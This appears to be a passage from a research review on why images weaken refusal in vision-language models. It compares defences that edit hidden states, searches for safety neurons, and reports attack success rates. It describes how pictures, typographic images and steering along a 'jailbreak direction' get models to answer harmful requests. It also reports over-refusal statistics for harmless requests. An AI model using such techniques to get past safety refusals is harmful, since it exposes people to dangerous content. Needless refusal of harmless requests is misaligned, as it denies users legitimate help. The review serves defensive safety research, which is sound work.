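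Harmless and jailbreak images shifted the hidden state in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 at that layer and at least 0.75 in all 15 cases. Yin and colleagues conclude that this direction mainly reflects the presence of an image. Jailbreak images shifted the state further in that direction than harmless images did.

The size of the recovery depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. These figures come from checking replies against a list of refusal phrases. When a language model judged the replies instead, refusal rates with images were already 81% to 95% before any intervention, and subtracting the shift raised them by an average of 8 percentage points instead of 41. Many replies that the phrase list counted as compliance were apparently soft refusals or deflections.

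### Images that make harmful requests look safe

CMRM removes the whole estimated shift, including any part unrelated to safety. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the safety-related part, and their evidence is the main support for the hidden-harm account.

The experiment used 160 requests with implicit harm from MM-SafetyBench. For example, a user might ask how to make "this product" beside a picture of a bomb. Each request came with a generated picture, a typographic image, and a combination of the two. For comparison, the experiment also used 160 ordinary requests from LLaVA's training data, with images in the same formats. Every input also had a text-only version, in which a caption replaced the image. The model wrote this caption itself, given the image and the request.

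In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, linear probes trained and tested on text-only versions of the inputs distinguished harmful from harmless ones with about 90% accuracy. Probes trained and tested on the versions with images reached only about 65%. When applied to the versions with images, the probes trained on text classified about 95% of the harmless inputs as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones.

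To measure the shift towards safety, Zou and colleagues defined a safety direction from the text twins, as the average hidden state of the harmless inputs minus that of the harmful ones:

$$s = \mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}$$

The cosine similarity between this and the average shift from captions to images was above 0.7 for harmful inputs that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank images also moved the hidden state towards the safe side.

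### Removing the safety component

Their method is called Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration (ShiftDC). Let $x_{\text{img}}$ be the final token's hidden state with the image, $x_{\text{cap}}$ the state with the caption, and $m = x_{\text{img}} - x_{\text{cap}}$ the shift between them. ShiftDC subtracts only the component of $m$ along $s$:

$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{img}} - \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

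An example in two dimensions shows what this does. Suppose that harmless text requests average (3, 2) and harmful ones (1, 1), so that $s = (2, 1)$. One harmful request has the hidden state (1, 1) with its caption and (2, 4) with its image. The shift is then $m = (1, 3)$, and its component along $s$ is

$$\frac{1\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 1}{2^2 + 1^2}\,(2,1) = (2,1)$$

Subtracting this from (2, 4) leaves (0, 3). The dot product with $s$ gives each state's position on the safety scale. The average harmful request scores 3 and the average harmless one 8. Adding the image raises the harmful request's score to 8, so it looks as safe as an average harmless request. The correction returns its score to 3. The rest of the shift, (−1, 2), is perpendicular to $s$, and ShiftDC keeps it because it may describe the picture.

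The corrected state always has the same safety score as the caption twin, whatever the numbers:

$$\hat{x} \cdot s = x_{\text{cap}} \cdot s$$

ShiftDC therefore copies the caption's safety score into the run with the image. Zou and colleagues report that harmful and harmless inputs with images became separable again after the correction, but this largely follows from the formula. The caption could have supplied all of the separation, so the result doesn't show that the run with the image contained a hidden sign of harm.

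### Harm recognised but not refused

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that an added image blocks the refusal. They object that implicit harm changes two things at once, because moving the harmful content into the image also removes the harmful words from the text. Harms such as fraud may also be impossible to recognise from a picture. They therefore kept the harmful request in the text and attached generated pictures, typographic images of its key words, or both.

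They compared 7,290 harmful inputs with 3,000 ordinary ones from LLaVA's training data, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B. The final token's hidden states formed three groups: harmless inputs, refused harmful inputs and answered harmful inputs. In LLaVA's layer 19, the direction of greatest variation separated harmless from harmful inputs, and the next one separated refused from answered ones. Linear probes distinguished the three groups nearly perfectly in the middle and deep layers. So the models represent answered harmful requests differently from harmless ones, whereas a simple version of the hidden-harm account would predict that the two look alike.

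Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave instructions for breaking into personal devices and ended with a warning that hacking is illegal. Wei and colleagues take such warnings as a sign that the model recognised the harm.

They define the jailbreak direction as the difference between the average states of answered and refused harmful inputs, scaled to length one:

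$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{refused}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{refused}} \rVert}$$

The jailbreak-related shift of an input is the part of its activation shift that lies along this direction, $\Delta h \cdot d$. In the middle and deep layers, it was larger for harmful inputs the model answered than for those it refused, and close to zero for harmless inputs. Both this shift and the attack success rate rose when pictures showed their harmful content more clearly or matched the request more closely.

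Their defence, JRS-Rem, removes this component from the final token when the model begins its answer. It acts only where the cosine similarity between $\Delta h$ and $d$ exceeds 0.2:

$$\hat{h} = h(I,T) - (\Delta h \cdot d)\, d$$

On HADES, a set of explicit harmful requests with images, removing half of the component along the jailbreak direction reduced the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 84.9% to 46.2%. Removing all of it reduced the rate to 12.4%, while removing an equal amount along a random direction left it at 84.2%. Adding the jailbreak direction to the states of refused harmful requests made the model answer 68% to 80% of them, depending on the strength, while adding a random direction made it answer at most 1.6%.

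### How far implicit harm supports the hidden-harm account

Wei and colleagues' objection to implicit harm applies fully to the evidence for ShiftDC that compares attack success between a harmful written question and a neutral question with an image, because both the wording and the modality change. It applies less to the probes, because the neutral request stays the same whether a caption or an image accompanies it. The model under test also wrote the caption, so it could describe much of the relevant content when asked.

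However, the caption makes an implicit harm explicit by putting the word "bomb" in the text, where the backbone learned to refuse it. A probe may find the harm more easily with the caption because the image hides it, or because a model asked only to make "this product" never retrieves that detail from the visual tokens. In the second case, the harmful content never reaches the final token, so the shift doesn't distort the model's perception of harm.

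The harmful and harmless inputs also came from different datasets, so the probes could have relied on differences in style. That makes the 90% score on text hard to trust, but it doesn't explain the 65% score with images, because relying on style would tend to raise the score. The low score is better evidence that the harm was hard to read at the final token.

The finding that text probes classified 70% of harmful inputs as safe has a separate weakness. Zhang and colleagues' swapped requests suggest that a general shift can move many inputs across a probe's boundary without changing the information the model has about them.

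Zou and colleagues also asked each model whether the request was harmful, which is the closest to a direct test of recognition. The models were less accurate with images than with text, and ShiftDC raised their accuracy with images to about the level they had with text. But the models were asked whether "the Request" was harmful, and the written request was neutral, so a model could have answered "no" about the text while detecting the harm in the picture.

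### A direction defined by its outcome

Wei and colleagues avoid the ambiguity of implicit harm, but they define the jailbreak direction by the outcome they want to explain. Take the average jailbreak-related shift of the answered inputs and subtract that of the refused inputs. With $t$ for the average state of the same requests without images, the difference is

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{refused}} \rVert \;-\; (t_{\text{answered}} - t_{\text{refused}}) \cdot d$$

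The first term is always positive. If the two groups of requests were alike along $d$ before the images were added, the second term is zero, and the answered group must have the larger shift, whatever made the model answer. A larger shift in the data used to define $d$ is therefore not independent evidence of the cause.

Tests on other data are more informative. A direction estimated from RedTeam2K, another collection of harmful requests, reduced the attack success rate on HADES to 13.6%, almost as low as with the direction estimated from HADES itself. Directions estimated from a single kind of harm, such as animal cruelty or financial harm, also worked on the other kinds. Together with the random controls, these results are good evidence that $d$ influences refusal in general. But Arditi and colleagues had already found such a direction in text models, and moving a model's activations along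 it reveals little about whether the model recognises harm.

That part of the argument depends on the three groups and the warnings. A linear probe can separate harmful from harmless inputs by their wording, because the harm is explicit in the text and the two kinds of input come from different sources. It is also unsurprising that refused inputs separate from answered ones, because the final token's state determines whether the answer begins with an apology. Neither result shows that the model used a representation of harm.

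The warnings are suggestive but have other possible explanations. Wei and colleagues detected them using a list of terms that includes "illegal" and "unethical" but also stock phrases such as "please note that" and "it is important to note", which appear in harmless advice as well. Even a clear warning at the end of an answer may not support the account, because the model may have recognised the danger only after reading its own harmful instructions as text.

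### Less able to detect harm, or less willing to refuse

Measuring how a model treats both harmful and harmless requests makes the two accounts easier to test. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* does this with 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, all in text. It covers 17 open models in 22 settings, because the researchers tested some models with reasoning mode both on and off.

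Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. With $z$ for the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, signal detection theory defines

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and the threshold $c$ measures the model's bias against refusing. If an image hid the harm in some requests more than in others, or made harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, $d'$ would fall. If it only increased the bias against refusing, $c$ would rise and $d'$ would stay the same.

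The table shows refusal rates without and with a blank image. A positive change in willingness means that the model refuses more.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Change in sensitivity | Change in willingness to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean version | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | +0.01 | −0.85 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mixed version | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% | +0.14 | +0.48 |
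| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | −0.75 | −0.29 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | 93.9% → 69.6% | 43.6% → 20.2% | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% | −0.47 | +0.52 |

In the Clean version of LLaVA-1.5, adding an image halved refusals of harmful requests but didn't make the model worse at distinguishing them from harmless ones. This result fits blocked refusal, but it also fits hidden harm if the image makes every request look somewhat safer. It doesn't fit the idea that the image makes harmful requests harder to tell from harmless ones. Pixtral-12B is the clearest exception, because its refusals became much less selective. Across the 22 settings, sensitivity to the difference between harmful and harmless requests showed no clear change in 11, fell in 8 and rose in 3.

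The same measures apply roughly to Zou and colleagues' probes. If the text probes' 10% error rate was the same for harmful and harmless inputs, $d'$ was about 2.6 on text. With images, the same probes flagged about 30% of harmful inputs and 5% of harmless ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.1. The threshold also rose by about 1.1. So with implicit harm, the image seems to have both raised the threshold and made the harm harder to detect.

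A blank image made the model stricter in 10 of the 22 settings and looser in only 7. Neither account predicts the increase in strictness. The two LLaVA checkpoints share an architecture, but one became stricter and the other looser. The developers of VLGuard, a safety dataset with pictures, released both checkpoints and included the dataset in the Mixed version's training. An image may therefore move the hidden state into a separate region in both models, while training determines how each model responds there. Yin and colleagues could not have observed an increase in refusals, because they tested only prompts that the model already refused as text.

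In the tests of MiMo-VL, the image came after the request. Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the hidden states of the request's words were identical with and without the image. Any sign of harm the model had formed there remained, but the model refused far fewer harmful requests with the image than without it. When the researchers stopped all positions after the image from attending to it, refusals rose from 67.9% to 96.0%, slightly above the rate for text alone.

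For explicit harm, this is strong evidence that an image can change the decision without erasing the signal of harm from the words of the request. It doesn't show whether that signal fails to reach the final token or reaches it but isn't used. The researchers make no claim about whether the model's judgement of harm changes.

### Where the accounts fit together

Much of the dispute may arise because the two sides use different names for overlapping directions. Zou and colleagues computed their safety direction from harmful and harmless text, and chose kinds of harm that the language backbone tends to refuse. The two groups of text therefore differed in refusal as well as in harm. A hidden state that moves towards "safe" along this direction may have lost information about the harm, or may only have moved away from refusal. The link between the safety shift and attack success is then less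 surprising, because a state that leads to a refusal should lie closer to the states of other refused inputs.

Yin and colleagues found some overlap of this kind. They computed a refusal direction from refused and answered text prompts and compared it with the shift caused by an image. (They call the refusal direction "CMRM-style", but the published CMRM method contrasts text with a meaningless image, which is nearly how they computed the image shift.) The cosine similarity was positive in all 15 cases and averaged 0.35, which is far above chance but too low for the two directions to be interchangeable.

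The accounts also describe different inputs, so both could be partly right. When the harm is in the text, the final token's state still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and the main change is in the model's tendency to refuse. When the harm is in the picture, it is harder to detect from the final token's state, but some of the information is still there. Using a direction taken from explicit requests, JRS-Rem reduced the attack success rate on implicit versions of the HADES requests from 67.0% to 35.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 66.8% to 9.2% for ShareGPT4V. The method doesn't change most ordinary inputs, so these harmful inputs must have differed from them along the jailbreak direction.

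A direct test would use harmful and harmless requests with similar wording to measure the harmfulness direction found in text models separately from the refusal direction. An image would be hiding the harm if it moved a request along the harmfulness direction, and blocking the refusal if it moved the request only along the refusal direction. Running the test on explicit and implicit versions of the same requests would show whether the answer depends on where the harm appears.

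A test of whether an added image hides the harm or blocks the refusal should also include recent models. Most of the detailed evidence for both accounts comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B and models of similar age, but five of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested refused explicit harm more than 90% of the time, regardless of the image.

### Effects on safety and on ordinary tasks

All three methods edit the hidden state at the final token, whereas token reweighting changes how much the backbone draws on particular visual tokens. In their original studies, CMRM and ShiftDC did little damage to ordinary abilities. CMRM lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 68.0% to 66.1%. ShiftDC lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about pictures, from 30.5 to 30.4.

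ShiftDC also reduced the attack success rate on FigStep's typographic images from 62.4% to 8.5%. On MM-SafetyBench's combined images, the rate fell from 70.5% to 43.6%. That average remains high because it includes categories such as financial and legal advice, which the model almost never refuses even in text. For illegal activity alone, the rate fell from 78.3% to 7.2%. Replacing the image with its caption reduced that rate to 12.4%, so much of the gain may come from the caption. But the replacement also lowered the MM-Vet score to 25.4, which suggests that ShiftDC preserves visual details that a caption leaves out.

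Wei and colleagues reran both methods alongside JRS-Rem on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three columns give attack success rates for explicit harm with combined images, where lower is better. The last three give scores on ordinary tasks, including MME, a test of yes-or-no questions about pictures.

| Method | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 49.8% | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
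| CMRM | 74.5% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 45.7% | 42.5% | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |

JRS-Rem did far better than the other methods in this comparison. Even when an attacker optimised an image patch with full knowledge of the defence, the attack succeeded on at most 14 of 100 harmful requests. However, JRS-Rem's developers ran the comparison, and they found much more damage from CMRM than the original study did. JRS-Rem's lead over ShiftDC also doesn't settle whether an added image hides the harm or blocks the refusal. JRS-Rem uses a direction chosen to separate answers from refusals, so it should be good at producing refusals even if the image also impaired the model's perception of harm.

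The best method also varies between models. In Yin and colleagues' audit, which did not include JRS-Rem, subtracting the average image shift gave the best balance of safety and ordinary ability for Pixtral-12B and tied for best with a version of ShiftDC for LLaVA-1.5. That version of ShiftDC did best for Qwen2-VL-2B. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a written instruction to ignore the image did better than all the direction-based methods. The image shifts of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were nearly perpendicular, and neither worked when applied to the other model.

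Scores on ordinary tasks are a poor measure of over-refusal. JRS-Rem has no effect on LLaVA's MME score because ordinary inputs rarely reach the defence's threshold, but a question about storing a handgun safely, with a photograph of the gun, might well reach it. For newer models, over-refusal could be a more important risk than harmful answers. Without any defence, Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 2.4% of the harmful requests in HADES, and JRS-Rem reduced that to 0.9%. The same model refused 77.6% of harmless but risky-sounding requests accompanied by a blank image.

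## Why refusal learned from text responds weakly to pictures

The hidden-harm and blocked-refusal accounts both assume that the language backbone still refuses harmful text about as well as it did before vision training. But that training changes the backbone's weights and could have damaged refusal directly. If so, the model would comply more often with harmful requests in any form, and pictures would not be the main problem.

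### Does vision training damage text safety?

To isolate the effect of vision training, researchers can give the same written requests, without images, to the original language model and to the backbone after vision training. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) did this with three pairs of models in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. Their benchmarks included AdvBench, which contains harmful instructions, and XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to shoot a person and how to shoot a photo. The table shows the share of requests each model answered before and after vision training.

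| Original model and multimodal version | AdvBench, harmful | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.3% → 6.5% | 9.5% → 26.5% | 74.0% → 91.2% |
| Vicuna-13B, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.4% → 2.1% | 5.5% → 10.0% | 75.2% → 85.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MiniGPT-v2 | 0.0% → 19.0% | 3.0% → 16.5% | 68.4% → 88.8% |

After vision training, all three backbones answered more of the harmful text requests, but also more of the harmless ones. In signal-detection terms, the XSTest figures imply that the threshold for refusing rose by 0.3 to 0.8, while sensitivity changed by less than 0.2. Vision training seems to have made these models more compliant in general without making them much worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless text.

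Harmful examples in the training data explain part of this. Zong and colleagues ran a safety classifier over LLaVA-1.5's data and found 247 unsafe samples. When retrained without them, the 7B model answered 22.5% of harmful XSTest requests, down from 26.5% but still far above Vicuna's 9.5%.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered both the texts and the images before training. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies still rose from 10.4% to 54.4% on average across two text benchmarks. Most of the increase came from WildJailbreak, which includes requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. On SorryBench, the other benchmark, the rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, so the model also became more compliant in general.

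*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh et al., 2024) is also often cited for this claim, but its evidence is less direct. It found that three multimodal models gave harmful answers more often than the language models they came from. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the increase was 6 percentage points on plain requests and 27.5 points on requests preceded by a jailbreak text. However, the multimodal models always received an image, either blank or related to the request, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of vision training from the effect of the image.

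Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *The VLLM Safety Paradox* that image input weakens refusal, rather than forgetting during fine-tuning. They mapped the last-layer features of harmful and harmless instructions. The two groups were clearly separate in the original language models and mostly separate in the fine-tuned backbones given text alone, but they overlapped when the input included an image.

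The method may explain most of the overlap. For inputs with images, Guo and colleagues averaged the features of all tokens, including, in LLaVA-1.5, 576 visual tokens that come before the instruction. The dataset pairs each safe image with both a harmful and a harmless instruction, so the visual tokens are identical in the two cases. Because these tokens dominate both averages, the averages would be similar even if the final token distinguished the instructions perfectly.

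Refusal rates are better evidence that the image matters more than the damage vision training does to text safety. Vision training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer rate on AdvBench by about 3 points. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, adding a picture raised the same model's rate of unsafe replies by about 60 points, with no change in its weights. *MMAligner* (2026) also compares text and multimodal versions of the same requests within each model. Across four models, the average refusal rate was 31.6% lower for the multimodal versions.

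*MMAligner* attributes this fall to the safety mechanism rather than to perception, because two other models judged the intent to be the same in at least 97% of cases. The multimodal versions therefore probably kept their harmful meaning, but the tested models may not have recognised it, since the judges were different and probably stronger models.

Lee and colleagues' attempts to repair models suggest that refusing harmful text and refusing harmful pictures are partly separate skills. Safety training with text preferences reduced one model's harmful replies to text from 64.7% to 40.9%, but its harmful replies to multimodal inputs only from 95.4% to 90.8%. Adding safety examples with pictures to another model's vision training reduced harmful replies much more on multimodal inputs (from 96.2% to 3.1%) than on text (from 54.4% to 44.8%). Other training schemes improved both, so the two skills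 are not completely separate.

Vision training can therefore weaken a model's safety on text, sometimes badly. But this does not explain why a backbone that still refuses a written request answers the same request when it is presented in an image.

### Crossing eight image conditions with three requests

The August 2026 study of safety neurons by Li and colleagues examines ten newer models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. It starts from 472 harmful intents that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, so the results describe models whose text refusal works and provide little evidence about requests that models often answer anyway.

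Each intent appears with three kinds of request: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. Each request appears under eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and three typographic images of the harmful request (in plain type, in handwriting and as a poster). The 24 combinations give about 11,300 inputs per model. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal, and the table shows the refusal rates for the most informative combinations.

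| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, harmful picture | Harmless request, harmful picture | Neutral request, harmful picture | Neutral request, typographic image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 18.6% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 41.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 25.4% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 96.8% | 24.8% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
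| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 17.5% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 97.5% | 17.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 5.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.4% | 8.4% | 55.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 17.4% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

Most of these models refuse harmful text whatever the image shows. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, a harmful picture sometimes turned a refusal into an answer, and in about half of those cases the model referred to the picture before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B refuses harmful text more often with any image than without one.

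Average refusal falls from 93% to 65% when the harm moves into the picture. For typographic images, where the models have to read the harmful words from the image, it is 88%, close to the rate for ordinary text. These models respond less reliably to a harmful scene than to harmful words in an image, so the main obstacle doesn't seem to be that the request arrives as pixels.

Part of the difference in refusal between scenes and written words may be justified. A typographic image contains the harmful request in words, whereas a picture only illustrates it. Some illustrations may show nothing harmful, like the ordinary office scenes produced from captions about fraud, and listing the steps of the activity may then be harmless.

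A harmful picture has little effect on refusal by itself. When the question was harmless, replacing an ordinary photograph with a harmful picture raised refusals by only about 4 points on average. Gemma-4-31B and InternVL3.5-8B refused slightly more often with the ordinary photograph. The questions were unrelated to the pictures, so some of these refusals may come from confusion about what the user wanted.

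### The search for safety neurons

Li and colleagues then searched each model's backbone for safety neurons twice, once with harmful text and once with harmful pictures and a neutral request. A neuron here is a single entry in one of the vectors that a layer computes, and a safety neuron is one whose activity makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful input.

Several controls make a false discovery less likely. The researchers labelled inputs by whether the model refused them, because labels based on content might have led them to neurons that just detect weapons. To test a neuron, they replaced its value with its average over safe requests, because setting it to zero could have disturbed the network in ways unrelated to safety.

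Changing almost any neuron has some effect, so each candidate had to stand out from 300 control neurons. With $\Delta_n$ for the average fall in the probability of a refusal when neuron $n$ has its safe value, the test statistic is

$$Z_n = \frac{\Delta_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{control}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same effect among the controls. Testing 500 useless candidates at the 5% level would still produce about 25 false discoveries. The researchers therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the confirmed neurons to 5%. They also ran the search three times, keeping the neurons they had already found at their safe values, because other neurons can take over when the main ones stop contributing.

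The text search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, 88 on average, or about 0.01% of the total. The picture search found 0 to 9, even though it covered one more type of component. The next table gives the average change in refusal when all the neurons in a set had their safe values. Two models had no visual neurons to test.

| Neurons silenced | Harmful request, all image conditions | Neutral request, harmful picture |
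|---|---|---|
| Text neurons | −43 points | −20 points |
| Visual neurons | +1 point | +5 points |

Silencing the visual neurons reduced refusals by 3 to 40 points on other pictures from the collection in which the researchers had found them. On the new pictures used for the table, silencing them reduced refusals in some models and increased them in others. Over 80% of the original collection came from a single dataset, and the neurons probably respond to features of that collection rather than to harm in general.

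### Refusals of pictures also use the text neurons

Refusals of harmful pictures depend partly on the text refusal mechanism, the neurons that the researchers found using text alone. Silencing these neurons reduced refusals of harmful pictures by an average of 20 points, almost a third of the original rate, and refusals of harmful requests by 43 points, almost half of the original rate. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, refusals fell more for harmful pictures (33 points) than for harmful requests (8 points).

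The text neurons also don't fully explain text refusal. In some models, silencing them mostly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" and left the decision to refuse in place. On harmful requests without an image, the drop in Qwen3.5-9B's refusals as judged by GPT-4o was only 9% of the drop measured by matching a list of such phrases. In other models the two measures fell by similar amounts, so the neurons there seem to affect the decision itself.

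The search found almost no visual neurons, but the models may still have a visual safety mechanism. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7% of the harmful pictures in the search, which left little refusal to trace. Gemma-4-31B is more informative because it refused over 90% of them and still had no confirmed visual neuron. If many neurons each contribute a small amount, no single one will stand out from the controls, so Li and colleagues describe visual safety as diffuse rather than absent.

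### Five directions for text and fifty for pictures

In a second analysis, Li and colleagues looked for the directions in hidden-state space that best separate harmful from safe inputs. They removed the $k$ best directions at one layer and used a list of refusal phrases to measure the change in refusal. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they repeated the test with random directions.

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Pictures | Pictures, random directions |
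|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The effect on text hardly grows beyond five directions, while the effect on pictures keeps growing up to fifty. The researchers conclude that about five directions capture text safety and that visual safety needs at least fifty.

The random-direction controls weaken that conclusion considerably. After subtracting their effect, removing one visual direction lowers refusals by 25 points and removing fifty lowers them by 28, so the first direction accounts for nearly all of the specific effect. For text, removing even a hundred directions reduced refusals by only 7 points, so the curve may have flattened because the intervention barely affected text refusal. In three other models, the visual effect also grew by 9 to 35 points between five and fifty directions,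 but random controls are available only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The difference in neuron counts is better evidence of an asymmetry than the difference in directions.

Pictures may also need more directions because they vary in more ways than short requests do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this need is specific to visual safety or common to visual information in general.

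### The same gap in natively multimodal models

Li and colleagues classify four of the ten models as natively multimodal: the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. These models had 51 to 130 text neurons and 0 to 9 visual ones, much like the adapted models. Attaching a vision encoder to a finished language model is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. A model can learn from pictures early and still receive most of its refusal training in text, but the study did not compare the models' safety data.

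The researchers intervened only in the backbone and did not examine the encoders or projectors, so their results can't show why a harmful picture triggers few safety neurons. An earlier stage may have lost the relevant detail, or the backbone may have received it and made little use of it.

### What the text refusal direction registers in pictures

If the backbone receives the harmful content, some of it may show up along the refusal direction learned from text. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed this direction from written requests alone and asked models to caption harmful and harmless images.

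In Gemma-3-4B, the final token's hidden state pointed strongly along the refusal direction for both harmful and harmless images. Strengthening each state's existing component along that direction therefore made the model refuse harmless images too, and at one layer it refused 96.4% of them.

The researchers attribute this to a component that all image inputs share. To estimate it, they averaged the hidden states for plain images in random colours, which have no harmful content. Their method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), subtracts this average $\mu$ from the hidden state $h$ before measuring its component along the refusal direction $\hat d$:

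$$s = \max\big(0,\; (h-\mu)^\top \hat d\big)\,\hat d$$

It then adds a multiple of $s$ to the original hidden state. If the component is negative, $s$ is zero and the hidden state doesn't change.

Suppose the component along the refusal direction is 8 for a harmful photograph, 5 for a harmless one and 6 for the average coloured image. Without subtraction, both photographs have positive scores, so MARS would push both towards refusal. Subtracting the average image's 6 leaves scores of 2 and −1, so MARS pushes only the harmful photograph towards refusal. The sign of the score now distinguishes the two photographs, although the subtraction adds no information about harm, since their scores still differ by 3.

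The table shows how much this matters. Each cell gives the refusal rate for harmful images, followed by the rate for harmless ones.

| Model | No intervention | MARS without the subtraction | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2% / 0.1% | 26.4% / 4.0% | 43.3% / 1.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.2% / 0.1% | 97.1% / 99.2% | 68.1% / 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2% / 0.5% | 72.8% / 63.9% | 70.4% / 10.3% |

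MARS raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate from 14.2% to 78.5% on harmful images, and to 2.2% on harmless ones. It left most models' accuracy on general questions almost unchanged, but Qwen3.5-9B's score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

The gap between harmful and harmless images in the last column is good evidence that harmful visual content reaches the final token and overlaps with the refusal direction for text. The gap also limits what we can conclude from the neuron study, because a signal can be useful without dedicated neurons. As in Xu and colleagues' test, however, the request was only for a description, so the high refusal rates show that the direction is sensitive to harmful content, but not that the model should have refused.

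MARS also does not explain why the models fail to refuse on their own. If they compared the raw component with a threshold learned from text, they would refuse nearly every image, yet Molmo2 refused 0.2% of the harmful images. Later layers must either discount the shared component or base the decision on something else.

This result is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that an image moves harmful written requests away from refusal. Wei and colleagues measured the change the image causes, whereas D'Incà and colleagues measured the whole hidden state during captioning.

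### Harmful wording with the same picture and intent

The neutral requests in the neuron study differ from the harmful ones in meaning as well as wording. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to change only the wording. Each of their pairs has the same unsafe image and the same underlying intent, but one request states the harm and the other sounds harmless. They call it cross-modal safety drift when the image makes a harmless-sounding request unsafe. In a pilot test, 98.3% of replies were safe when the text expressed the harm, compared with 53.3% when the image did.

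Researchers measured hidden states in the middle of the layers that most influence refusal, using a refusal axis and a second axis meant to capture the input's meaning. In both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, a request with harmful wording and a version that conveyed the same intent through a picture were close on the meaning axis, but the harmful wording was clearly nearer to refusal on the refusal axis. Evidently, a picture moves the model less towards refusal than words with the same intent do.

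One axis captures only a small part of the meaning, so it is uncertain how much of the meaning stayed the same. A harmless-sounding request also gives the model less reason to assume harmful intent, even if the researchers had one in mind. Some of the difference may therefore be appropriate caution about accusing the user.

Xiao and colleagues also read 200 unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL-8B, half to harmful images and half to joint hazards. In 37%, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous element. In the other 63%, it responded to that element but missed its implications for safety. In one case, it correctly identified a firearm in the picture and then gave general advice on swapping its components. So in most of these failures, the relevant content had reached the part of the model that writes the answer.

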